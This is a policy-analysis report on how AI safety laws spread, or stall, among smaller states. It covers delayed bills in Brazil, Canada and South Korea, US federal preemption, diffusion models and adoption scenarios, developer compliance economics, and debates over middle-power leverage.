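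### Delayed and weakened AI bills

In 2025 and 2026, several smaller states delayed or dropped an AI bill, or softened how they would apply a law. The table gives the reasons officials or observers have offered.

| Country | What happened | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Lower house repeatedly put off a vote on the Senate's AI bill | Unfinished text, elections, deputies close to technology companies |
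| Britain | Government delayed its planned AI law | Reportedly, alignment with the United States |
| Canada | AI bill died in January 2025 | Early end of the parliamentary session |
| Chile | Bill of May 2024 still before Congress in June 2026 | Unclear |
| Colombia | Two bills lapsed | Crowded legislature, business opposition |
| South Korea | Law took effect in January 2026 with fines suspended | Unclear, though the law also aims to support industry |

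Brazil has the best-documented delay. Its Senate passed the AI bill in December 2024. In June 2026, Hugo Motta, the president of the lower house, postponed the vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The lower house still had the bill in October, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

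In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, the columnist Matheus Leitão (2026) blames a group of deputies aligned with the technology platforms for delaying both the AI bill and a separate bill on competition in digital markets, which they portray as a route to censorship. The lower house took the competition bill off its agenda on 17 November for lack of consensus (Oliveira and Feitosa, 2026, *Sem consenso, votação do PL das big techs é adiada na Câmara*) and postponed the vote again a week later (Altoé, 2026, *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*).

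The American government had attacked the competition bill directly. Members of Congress wrote to Brazil's finance ministry about it, and the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil's trade practices, including digital trade. Brazil did not withdraw the bill, which is evidence against simple coercion. But foreign pressure may also work through domestic allies, and a deputy who fears American tariffs can easily cite free speech as the reason for postponing a vote.

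Canada gave up its digital tax under trade pressure, but its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had already died a month before the American memorandum, when Parliament's session ended early. The United States may still be influencing what replaces the act. In July 2026 two Democrats in Congress asked the US Trade Representative whether technology companies had used the review of the US–Canada–Mexico trade agreement to block AI standards (Budryk (2026), in *Congressional Democrats press USTR on reduced AI regulation powers in USMCA update*). Their question does not establish that any company did so.

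South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 cannot be a response to Trump's tariffs, because the National Assembly passed the law in December 2024, before he returned to office. The decision to suspend the fines is harder to interpret. By then South Korea had promised that its laws on digital services would not create unnecessary barriers for American companies, but the suspension also helped South Korean companies, so the government could have wanted it without foreign pressure. American complaints have covered government contracts as well as regulation. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*, the US objected in a trade report to South Korea limiting bids for advanced chips and cloud services to local companies.

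Some governments may simply prefer light rules. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and similar countries favour international harmonisation and non-binding rules, partly because foreign companies hold most of the private power in AI. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, although CERRE says its sponsors are not responsible for the contents.

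### Learning, coercion or competition for investment

Delay can be a sensible response to new evidence. The EU wrote detailed duties, then found that the standards and regulators they depended on were not ready. A country with fewer specialists has good reason to expect the same trouble, and it can save money by waiting for the European standards. A government that delays for these reasons has learned from the EU's experience, though the EU itself was reacting to its own difficulties.

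The less flattering explanation is that governments are giving way to tariff threats or trying to attract AI companies with weaker rules, and are using late standards as an excuse. Canada and Pakistan have already dropped digital taxes under pressure, and a small exporting country has more to lose from a tariff than from not having an AI law.

Which duties a government delays would help to separate these explanations. A government that had learned from the EU would postpone duties that need technical standards and keep those that don't, such as telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. A government under American pressure would be more likely to weaken duties that fall on American developers, including frontier safety duties that the EU has kept. A government competing for investment would probably follow rival countries' concessions and extend its own to any company that might build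 a data centre or open an office.

Brazil's postponement in June 2026 came after the EU proposed its delay, so Brazilian legislators could have been following Europe. Canada's bill died ten months before that proposal, so it could not have been a response to it. Records of private meetings would be better evidence than public statements, as leaked cables were for drug-trial data.

The US Supreme Court has struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, although other trade laws still let him threaten new ones. If tariffs were holding AI bills back, the countries that export most to the United States should have become more willing to pursue them after the ruling. If missing standards were the obstacle, bills should start to advance once the EU publishes the standards.

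### Federal action against state AI laws

Inside the United States, the federal government has more power to stop regulation, because Congress can override state law. It has not yet done so for AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025 the administration issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS's comparison of frontier AI rules. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

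In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the bill would preempt laws on AI development, which would probably include the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

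States kept passing AI laws despite the threats. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order, and Illinois passed its law seven months later. An executive order cannot void a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do it. Actual preemption would matter far more than threats, since preemption cut American cities' odds of adopting smoking rules by 94%.

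By September 2026, members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, but in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) expected slow progress. The only AI measure with a plausible chance before the November midterms was about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Democrats won both chambers in those elections and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A federal standard could be stricter than the administration wants and still bar states from going further. It would give smaller countries a new text to copy and make it harder for Washington to attack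 a similar duty abroad as discrimination.

### Washington's interest in testing

The administration became more interested in AI safety after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which models with significant security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June was much weaker. According to CSIS, it set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the federal government access to models before release.

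On 12 June the government also issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Anthropic's Fable model. The directive was binding, but it protected American security and gave other governments no information about the models' risks. It also showed that Washington could cut off foreign users' access to a model.

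## How fast the rules spread, and a range for AI safety provisions

Data protection laws took about 30 years to reach 50 countries, while bans on human cloning took about 19 and plastic bag bans less than 20. AI safety provisions have barely started to spread, and among smaller states only South Korea appears to have one in force. The older cases suggest a very wide range for how fast others might follow.

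### The cases compared

| Rule | First adopter | Trigger | Main route | Cost to the adopter | Years to about 50 countries | Enforcement | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City smoking rules | American cities, mostly after 1975 | Health concerns | Learning, plus the other three | Fear of losing diners | Does not apply | Not measured | Rare |
| Private pensions | Chile, 1981 | Chile's early returns | Learning, helped by lenders | High | Never; 30 countries by 2014 | At least three laws stalled | 18 of 30 |
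| Exclusive rights over trial data | 14 rich countries before 1990 | Trade and EU accession talks | Coercion | Dearer medicines | Unknown | Not measured | Unknown |
| Plastic bag bans | Bhutan, 1999 | Litter, blocked drains | Local causes, then emulation in East Africa | Low where few firms made bags | Under 20 | Strict in Rwanda, 12 years late in Kenya | Several countries had to ban bags again |
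| Human cloning bans | Spain, 1988 | Dolly the sheep, 1997 | Common shock | Very low | About 19, or 11 after Dolly | Hardly tested | Some bans were temporary |
| Data protection laws | Sweden, 1973 | EU limits on data transfers, from 1995 | Emulation, with EU rewards for a few | Moderate, for most businesses | About 30 | Often late or weak | None known; many revised |
| AI safety institutes | Britain and the US, 2023 | Summits | Emulation | Low | Not reached | No powers outside the EU | None closed; two renamed |
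| General AI laws outside the EU | Peru, 2023 | EU proposal, ChatGPT | Selective emulation | Unclear | Not reached | Barely begun | Bills lapsed |
| Frontier safety duties | EU, 2024 | Biden's order, company promises | Shared experts and copying | Low without local developers, apart from American pressure | Not reached | Barely begun | None |

Most of the rules that spread quickly put little burden on governments or domestic industry. Few countries had cloning laboratories or large bag factories to protect, and a government can open an AI safety institute with a few borrowed officials. Legislators could also explain each of these policies in a sentence.

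The fast cases had different triggers. The cloning of Dolly the sheep alarmed many governments in the same week. Plastic bag bans responded to local problems that became serious in different years, and countries set up AI safety institutes around the dates of summits. Enforcement also differed, as Rwanda jailed bag smugglers, while most countries that banned cloning have had no violators to prosecute.

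Burdensome rules can also spread if countries would lose more by refusing them. Many countries with no drug industry accepted exclusive rights over trial data because the United States or the EU made them part of a larger deal. Nobody is offering such a deal for AI safety provisions, and American trade policy discourages them.

### The S-curve formula

The usual formula for an S-curve is

share = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

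Here *t* is the year and *t*₀ is the midpoint, the year when half of all states have the rule. The growth rate *r* sets how steep the curve is. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a factor of *e* to the power *r* each year. Going from 10% of states to 50% raises that ratio ninefold, which takes about 2.2 / *r* years. The formula implies that the yearly chance that a state without the rule adopts it is about *r* times the share of states that already have it.

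The number of countries with a data protection law rose from 76 in 2011 to 132 in 2019. If all 193 members of the UN are potential adopters, the odds rose from 76/117, or 0.65, to 132/61, or 2.16. So

*r* = ln(2.16 / 0.65) / 8 ≈ 0.15

At that rate, a rule needs about 15 years to go from 10% of states to half. The midpoint falls around 2014.

The actual spread took longer because it started more slowly. Greenleaf and Cottier, in *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, count 10 new countries with laws in the 1970s, 10 in the 1980s, 20 in the 1990s, 40 in the 2000s and 62 in the 2010s. The same calculation gives an *r* of 0.07 for the 1980s, 0.08 for the 1990s, 0.10 for the 2000s and 0.14 for the 2010s. About 10% of countries had a law by the end of 1989, and half had one 23 years later, in about 2012.

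The estimated growth rate after 2019 depends heavily on the assumed number of potential adopters, because most have already adopted. Greenleaf counted 172 countries in March 2025, which implies an *r* of 0.22 with 193 potential adopters, higher than before 2019. But 193 is too low, because his list includes some jurisdictions outside the UN. With 210, *r* would rise only slightly, from 0.14 in 2011–2019 to 0.16 afterwards.

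Cloning bans spread faster. If five countries had a ban before Dolly and 50 of the UN's 192 members had one by November 2007, *r* was about 0.24, and going from 10% of countries to half would take nine years. The starting count is uncertain. If ten countries had bans before Dolly, *r* falls to 0.17 and the same rise would take thirteen years.

### What makes a policy spread quickly

American states copy each other much faster than countries do. Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, fitted curves to 81 state policies. In his model, the coefficient *a* measures outside pressure that affects all states at once, and *b* measures the states' influence on each other. When *a* is zero, the model becomes the S-curve above, with *b* in place of *r*. The right-hand column shows his estimates of *b* converted into years, ignoring outside pressure.

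| Policy | *b* | Years from 10% to 50% of eventual adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Amber Alerts (public appeals about abducted children) | 3.01 | 0.7 |
| Child welfare, average of 8 policies | 1.28 | 1.7 |
| Charter schools | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| Professional licensing, average of 5 policies | 0.27 | 8 |
| Restaurant smoking bans | 0.19 | 11 |

Boushey attributes the differences to political attention. Child welfare policies are simple and popular, so legislators rush to copy them. Licensing rules interest few voters and annoy the professions they regulate. The groups are small, so the differences between them are only suggestive. He also included only policies that at least ten states had adopted, so his averages probably overstate how fast policies usually spread.

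Outside pressure changes the shape of the adoption curve. The federal government tied highway money to laws requiring motorcycle helmets, and *a* for those laws was 0.31, compared with an average of 0.02 across all 81 policies. With that much pressure, about 27% of states would adopt in the first year even if they ignored each other.

#### Salience, complexity and fit

Sean Nicholson-Crotty compared 57 state policies and found that their speed of spread depended on both how much the public cared about them and how complex they were. Public attention speeds up a simple policy more than a complicated one, because legislators can copy the simple one without waiting for expert advice. He classed a policy as fast if more than half of its adopters acted in the first third of the period. He therefore counted bottle deposits as fast because ten states had adopted them by 1986, although only one more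 followed by 2002.

*Building a Better Speed Trap* (2016) replaced the two classes with a continuous score that also accounts for states that never adopted. On this score, bottle deposits spread the slowest of 172 policies. The combined effect of salience and complexity still held, and federal incentives made policies spread faster. *Policy Diffusion Speed* (2022), a replication on a larger database, again found that complexity weakens the effect of salience, but the result varied widely between the database's component datasets. The idea is plausible, but it isn't a sound basis for calculating how many years a policy will take to spread.

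Makse and Volden's *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* looked at 27 criminal justice policies from 1973 to 2002. A policy's advantage over what it replaced, its complexity and its compatibility with past practice all affected the chance of adoption. Frontier safety duties fit poorly with past practice in most countries, which have no agency that inspects software developers. The duties vary in complexity, and a duty to publish a safety framework is among the simpler ones.

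#### Ready-made texts

A finished text saves legislators work. Boushey notes that laws on reporting child abuse spread quickly because a network of professional groups circulated a model law. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) traces such state-by-state campaigns to the women's suffrage movement. These campaigns often relied on organisations with a national office and local branches. Texts on frontier AI exist for legislators to copy, including California's law and Anthropic's draft federal bill, but the groups that promote them work mostly in the United States and Europe.

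#### Whether diffusion has quickened

The speed scores in *Building a Better Speed Trap* rise steadily for policies that started after 1965. DellaVigna and Kim also found that the average yearly chance of a state adopting a given law rose from 3% in the early decades to 5% recently. The increase came from laws that reached 11 to 20 states within ten years. The share of laws that reached more than 20 states in that time did not change.

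Very fast adoption dates back at least to the 1960s, when Medicaid, the health programme for poor Americans, reached 26 states in its first year, 37 within two years and nearly all within four. The federal government paid at least half the cost. When the federal government later offered to pay almost the whole cost of expanding Medicaid, many Republican states still refused.

### Four dates for every law

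A law has at least four dates: when someone proposes it, when the legislature enacts it, when companies must obey it, and when a regulator first enforces it. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, the EU adopted it in 2016, and it applied from May 2018. In February 2019, Privacy Laws & Business reported that the French regulator had fined Google €50 million, one of the earliest large penalties. The process took about seven years, even with experienced regulators.

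Other countries can take longer to put a law into effect after enacting it. South Africa's data protection law took eight years to become fully enforceable. India only recently introduced the rules that bring its data protection law into force, according to Simpson. South Korea began applying its AI law 13 months after enacting it and delayed fines for at least another year.

Pending bills give some warning of new laws. *Global Data Privacy Laws 2019* (Greenleaf, 2019) reports that at least 28 countries without a data privacy law had an official bill in early 2019. Thirty countries passed laws over the next four years, though the totals don't show how many of them were among the 28. *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (MLex, 2023) reports that at least 20 more countries were considering laws in 2023. Ten countries passed laws in the following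 two years. Draft AI laws may be less likely to pass, because most of the opposition to data protection had faded by then, while two AI bills have already failed in Colombia.

### How little the first adopters reveal

Early adoptions give some information about the growth rate but almost none about where the curve will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that at the start of an S-curve nearly everyone is still a potential adopter, so whatever will eventually slow the spread has not yet affected the data. The paper constructs curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 that match exactly until each nears half of its own ceiling, and no amount of early data could distinguish them.

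The early adopters may also be a different kind of state from the rest. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which 10% of the population caught the disease easily, while the behaviour of the other 90% differed between the two simulations. The case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Similarly, South Korea's adoption of AI rules may be a poor guide to what Paraguay will do, because South Korea has a large AI industry.

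Forecasters who estimate an S-curve's ceiling from the data tend to set it too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues cite a COVID-19 forecast, published in July 2020, that put total infections worldwide at 14 million. The real number was more than ten times higher by the following year.

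Assuming that every state will eventually adopt causes the opposite error, as national AI strategies show. Faveri and Bhasin's sample contains three strategies from 2017, and they report that 49 countries had one by the end of 2020. A curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 193, has a growth rate (*r*) of about 1.0 and predicts 190 countries by the end of 2025, but the actual number was 95. Doubling the 2017 count to allow for missing strategies barely changes the prediction.

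Some policies stop spreading after a handful of adopters. Mallinson and Jansa mention the Health Care Compact, a response to President Obama's health reform. Only four conservative states had joined the compact when researchers studied it. As a partial remedy, Mallinson and Jansa point to "cure" models, which estimate the chance that a state will never adopt a policy. These estimates can still be wrong if politics changes later.

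Forecasts are more accurate once most states have acted. Greenleaf and Cottier projected in 2020 that more than 200 countries and territories would have data privacy laws by the end of the decade. At the recent pace of 5.4 a year, the total will be about 198.

### Three scenarios for AI safety provisions

The UN has 164 members besides the United States, China and the 27 members of the EU. One of the 164, South Korea, has a frontier safety duty. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway could become the next three by adopting the EU's rules, and the middle and fast scenarios include them from the start. The figures are for enacted laws, and enforcement could easily come two to eight years later.

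| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters at the start (end of 2026) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Growth rate *r* | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Precedent for that rate | Data protection in the 2000s | Data protection, 2011–2019 | AI safety institutes, 2023–2026 |
| Adopters by the end of 2030 | 1 or 2 | 7 | 35 |
| Adopters by the end of 2035 | 2 | 14 | 139 |
| 10% of smaller states (16) | 2055 | 2036 | 2029 |
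| Half of smaller states (82) | 2077 | 2051 | 2033 |

The slow scenario assumes that the US government keeps treating compute thresholds as discrimination against American companies, and that no accident makes voters care about frontier models. Smaller states would keep passing general AI laws that don't cover these models. The spread could also stop completely, which the formula doesn't allow for.

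In the middle scenario, American pressure eases or turns out to be mostly talk. A few governments with AI companies or safety institutes follow South Korea, and a regional body writes a model clause that its members can copy. The assumed growth rate is slightly high, because AI laws bring no equivalent of an EU adequacy decision.

The fast scenario needs a shock comparable to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, such as a deadly attack that investigators trace to a frontier model. It also needs a short text ready to copy, such as a duty to publish a safety framework. Many of the resulting laws would probably be symbolic, since few of these governments could hire specialists as quickly as they could pass a bill.

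Small changes in the assumptions change the dates a lot. If the three European countries don't adopt the EU's duties, the midpoint in the middle scenario moves from 2051 to 2060. If only half of smaller states would ever adopt, the fast scenario gives 30 adopters instead of 35 in 2030, but 75 instead of 139 in 2035. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart by counting laws in 2030.

The slow and middle scenarios look more likely than the fast one for duties that governments mean to enforce, because the rules are complicated, most voters have not seen the harm, and the strongest outside pressure is against adoption. Without a major accident, a reasonable guess is that 2 to 15 smaller states will have adopted such duties by the end of 2035.

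### Compared with forecasts of AI progress

Published forecasts of AI progress differ even more than these scenarios do. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so a gap of almost 70 years suggests that the researchers had no firm view of the timing.

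If the 2027 scenario is roughly right, smaller states' laws will arrive too late on all three curves, since even the fast one gives only 7 adopters by the end of that year. If the 2047 date is closer to right, the growth rate matters a great deal, because by the end of that year the slow curve gives 8 smaller states, the middle one about 60 and the fast one nearly all of them.

AI is spreading much faster than laws about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI tools, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. Where few people use AI, legislators will probably hear little from voters about its risks.

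If the rules spread slowly, copied compute thresholds also have more time to become outdated. In the middle scenario, the rules take ten years to reach 16 smaller states. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in that time.

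## What smaller states' AI laws can change

Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a smaller state that copies a safety duty may have no company at home to apply it to. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. It identified 382 provisions on general-purpose AI, of which only 85 (22%) were binding, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of the binding ones. Most duties fell on organisations that governments could already reach, such as public bodies, online platforms and banks. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding duty in force for developers to report serious AI incidents.

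### A developer's choice in a small market

A foreign developer that sells in a small country can comply with the country's AI law, leave the market, or stay and ignore the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes a profit of $4 million a year there. The required tests and documents would cost $20 million a year, and dealing with the local regulator would cost another $1 million. Complying would turn the profit into a $17 million loss, so the developer would rather leave than comply.

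Ten similar countries with ten different laws would each present the developer with the same loss. If they adopted one text and accepted the same tests and documents, the developer would pay the $20 million only once. Let *n* be the number of countries, *p* the yearly profit in each, *v* the local cost in each and *F* the shared cost. Complying everywhere then beats leaving everywhere when

*n* × (*p* − *v*) > *F*

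With these figures, the group needs at least seven countries.

| Situation | Profit before compliance | Cost of compliance | Profit after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country with its own text | $4 million | $21 million | −$17 million |
| Ten countries with ten texts | $40 million | $210 million | −$170 million |
| Ten countries with one text | $40 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| One country whose text matches duties the developer already meets | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million |

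The last row is the most realistic for now, because the leading developers already prepare safety frameworks for the EU and California. A small state can probably get them to comply with a similar duty without partners. Such a duty would hardly change how they train or test models, and would mainly give the local regulator its own copy of the documents and perhaps a right to hear about incidents. A stricter duty could change more but would need the larger group.

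The developer might also ignore the law. If ten countries used one text, it would earn $40 million by ignoring the law and $10 million by complying, so it would comply only if it saw at least a 75% chance of losing all ten markets. A fine of $20,000, South Korea's maximum, would make almost no difference. In the last row, a 25% chance of losing the market would be enough to make it comply.

A developer may doubt that countries will block its model, even when ten threaten to do so together, because blocking it would hurt them too. The developer may also leave a profitable market to discourage other countries from copying the law, or ask the US government to threaten tariffs.

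### Acting together

Existing thresholds make a shared text harder to write. The EU and South Korean thresholds differ tenfold and work differently. A developer can contest the EU's presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, while South Korea's duty applies only if the model also meets conditions on whether it is state of the art and how severe its risks are. Schwab and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 jurisdictions with a definition identify the models they cover by a written description or by the type of content produced, so those definitions contain no number to harmonise.

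Governments could avoid some of these problems by setting conditions on the AI systems they buy. If the governments of several large economies asked for the same test results before buying a system, a developer that wanted the contracts would have to supply them, and no government would have to block a service. Under its 2026 procurement guideline, Japan already asks suppliers for evidence without favouring domestic suppliers.

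A small state could also rely on the EU's powers. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal for governments to record serious incidents in the categories used by the EU's Code of Practice and share the records with the AI Office. The Office could then use its powers over developers to act on a small state's evidence, but the EU would decide which cases to pursue, and the Office already has too few resources for its job.

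### Chips, data centres and energy

A few countries control goods that AI developers need wherever they sell their models. The Netherlands, an EU member that issues its own export licences, makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, while South Korea supplies memory and Japan supplies materials and equipment. These countries could slow a developer by refusing to export, even if it has no customers in any of them.

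In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that this leverage is real but calls using it "economically suicidal". He worries that a government might use it anyway if AI damaged its economy badly enough. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence, so they would be risking their security as well as their export income.

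The leverage may be more useful in negotiations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. It anticipates that other states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join them. States that supply chips could therefore gain a say in a treaty they had no power to impose.

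Data centres and energy give a country less influence over AI developers, because a developer can usually build elsewhere. The host has more influence once the data centres are built, but using it could deter future investors. In all these cases, the influence comes from a country's industry and its export or planning laws, so copying California's safety law alone doesn't provide it.

### A model for a larger state to copy

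In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein argues that small states should serve as "testing grounds for new approaches to governance". She leads AI work for the digital strategy of the Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people. Officials there can bring every relevant decision-maker into one room, then try an approach and revise it within months. She points out that the EU allocated about €1 billion to its AI Act and still fell behind, with only 8 of 27 member states naming a single point of contact.

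The Cayman Islands has no dedicated AI regulator, and Deasey-Weinstein thinks creating one would make no sense at its size. She wants the financial regulator and the Ombudsman to handle AI risks. Existing regulators can act quickly because they already have power over the companies they supervise. The United Arab Emirates' central bank, for example, issued AI guidance that is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. But an AI failure may cause no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, and so trigger none of the duties these regulators enforce.

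A larger government can learn from such experiments only if they produce results, and Deasey-Weinstein does not report any yet. The Cayman Islands could test how banks report AI incidents but learn little about supervising a frontier developer, because nobody trains frontier models there. South Korea is better placed to learn about this, if one of its own developers crosses the threshold. Writing rules quickly also gives a small government no extra power over a company in California.

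### The tipping point at a third of states

Smaller states might also change what other governments consider normal. In Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's theory, campaigners first persuade a few states to adopt a new norm. After a tipping point, other states adopt it quickly because they want legitimacy, want to fit in or care what others think of them. Eventually people take the norm for granted.

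Women's suffrage is one of their main examples. After the American campaign began in 1848, it took more than 80 years for 20 countries, about a third of those existing at the time, to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the 20 years after 1930. Until then, every country that acted had faced strong pressure from campaigners at home, but afterwards some acted without it. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to adopt women's suffrage, well before the United States and Britain.

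Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that tipping rarely happens before a third of states adopt a norm, and that nobody had explained why it happens. They did not claim that a third guarantees success. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because it cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. A country that neither made nor used landmines, for example, was not critical to banning them.

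#### The landmine treaty

Their other example is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. They count 60 supporting states by May 1997, about a third of all states, and say 124 ratified it that December. The 124 must be signatories, since only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified the treaty in 1997.

The tipping point is also hard to date. In December 1996, 115 states co-sponsored a UN resolution urging governments to pursue a binding ban, so a majority publicly backed the goal five months before the supposed tipping point. France and Britain, which produced mines, joined the negotiations in April and May 1997. Their decisions may explain the later rush better than the number of supporters does.

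It also helped that the negotiators met outside the UN's Conference on Disarmament, where any member could have blocked them, as happened later with human cloning at UNESCO. Austria had a draft ready, and in October 1996 Canada invited governments to finish a treaty by the end of 1997.

The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan never joined the landmine treaty. Petrova studied this treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and argues that a norm can gain support *because* great powers oppose it, when campaigners and leading states organise the effort. American hostility to foreign AI rules might therefore help a coalition present itself as independent. But landmine negotiators did not face the tariff threats that Washington now makes over digital rules.

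Although the norm against landmines was widely accepted, by early 2026 the treaty had begun to lose members that felt threatened by a neighbour outside it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew after Russia, which had never joined, used mines extensively in Ukraine. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently and that the treaty has 162 members. Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the casualties partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

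#### The nuclear ban treaty

The UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, adopted in 2017, is a less encouraging precedent. It took effect in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it, and now has 75 members out of 197 eligible states. Only nine of them have joined since membership reached a third of eligible states (66). The treaty's growth rate since the fiftieth ratification is about 0.10, the same as in the slow scenario for AI safety provisions. No nuclear-armed state has joined.

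Smaller states' AI laws are more like the nuclear treaty than the landmine treaty. Members of the landmine treaty had mines to destroy, and some had factories to close, while members of the nuclear treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up. Similarly, almost none of the smaller states has a frontier AI developer to restrain. But AI developers have customers in the countries that adopt these laws, which gives those countries some economic influence over developers that they lack over nuclear-armed states.

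The 27 EU members already have frontier safety duties, so 38 smaller states would have to adopt them for the total to reach 65, a third of the UN's 193 members. That would happen in about 2031 in the fast scenario, 2043 in the middle one and 2065 in the slow one. Even then, the United States and China would be the critical states, because their developers build the models that the norm is meant to make safer.

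### The dispute over middle powers

Some campaigners think smaller states should try to influence AI development anyway. ControlAI, a group that wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues that two or three highly motivated middle powers could do much to bring about such a ban. These countries might build public support or start negotiations that the United States later takes over. Critics reply that only American leadership can work, and that many in Congress scorn even the EU's AI Act.

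The proposed superintelligence treaty led by the United States and China takes almost the opposite approach to ControlAI's. It limits the number of parties so that they can respond quickly, and adds others only when needed. The two approaches could be combined if a few smaller states campaigned for the treaty and the two great powers then negotiated it.

#### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks trying to govern American AI from abroad is misdirected, because a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the American government for help. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective tool, but doubts that the EU will enforce it once doing so becomes costly. He argues that foreign rules worked best when officials could settle them quietly, as with the GDPR. In his view, "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over" because governments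 now watch AI and foreign technology rules closely.

He also thinks the campaign does harm because it lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as European imports and makes governments elsewhere distrust advocates who ask them to use scarce influence on a global cause. He describes a plan by ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture as middle powers threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He credits the two groups with being honest about how much pressure would be needed, but thinks a coalition of middle powers would not hold together because each member would gain by defecting.

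Leicht wants safety advocates to help these countries prepare for AI deployment instead. They could strengthen defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and plan for a world in which income moves from local workers to American AI companies. He adds that countries strengthened this way might eventually influence AI development after all.

#### Replies to Leicht

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the governments they studied have "already made the pivot that Leicht recommends", because their rules mainly cover how organisations use AI. Leicht's criticism therefore applies more to campaigners than to legislators, who have placed few binding duties on developers.

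The EU example is also less settled than he suggests. The AI Office gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026, months after he wrote. If it fines an American company and the fine still stands after Washington responds, his argument will look much weaker.

A government doesn't always have to choose between influencing AI development and preparing for deployment. Hospitals and banks need reports of a model's dangerous failures to use it safely, and the same reports could show other governments that the developer has a problem. But Leicht has a good point about staff, because a government with five AI specialists can't easily spare two to review safety frameworks that the EU's AI Office is already reading.

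### Costs and benefits of weak laws

A small state can lose services without blocking them, because a developer may decline to release a model there. Copied rules can also fit a country badly, as Arias Rivera warned about Colombia's bill. Without official guidance, companies design their own compliance systems for each country, and these are expensive to merge later.

An unenforced law can also falsely reassure voters and other governments, as some data protection laws have. Schwab and colleagues found that nearly 70% of outright prohibitions on AI uses or abilities specified no way to detect violations. They also found that 19 of the 27 incident-reporting provisions they examined specified no consequence for failing to report.

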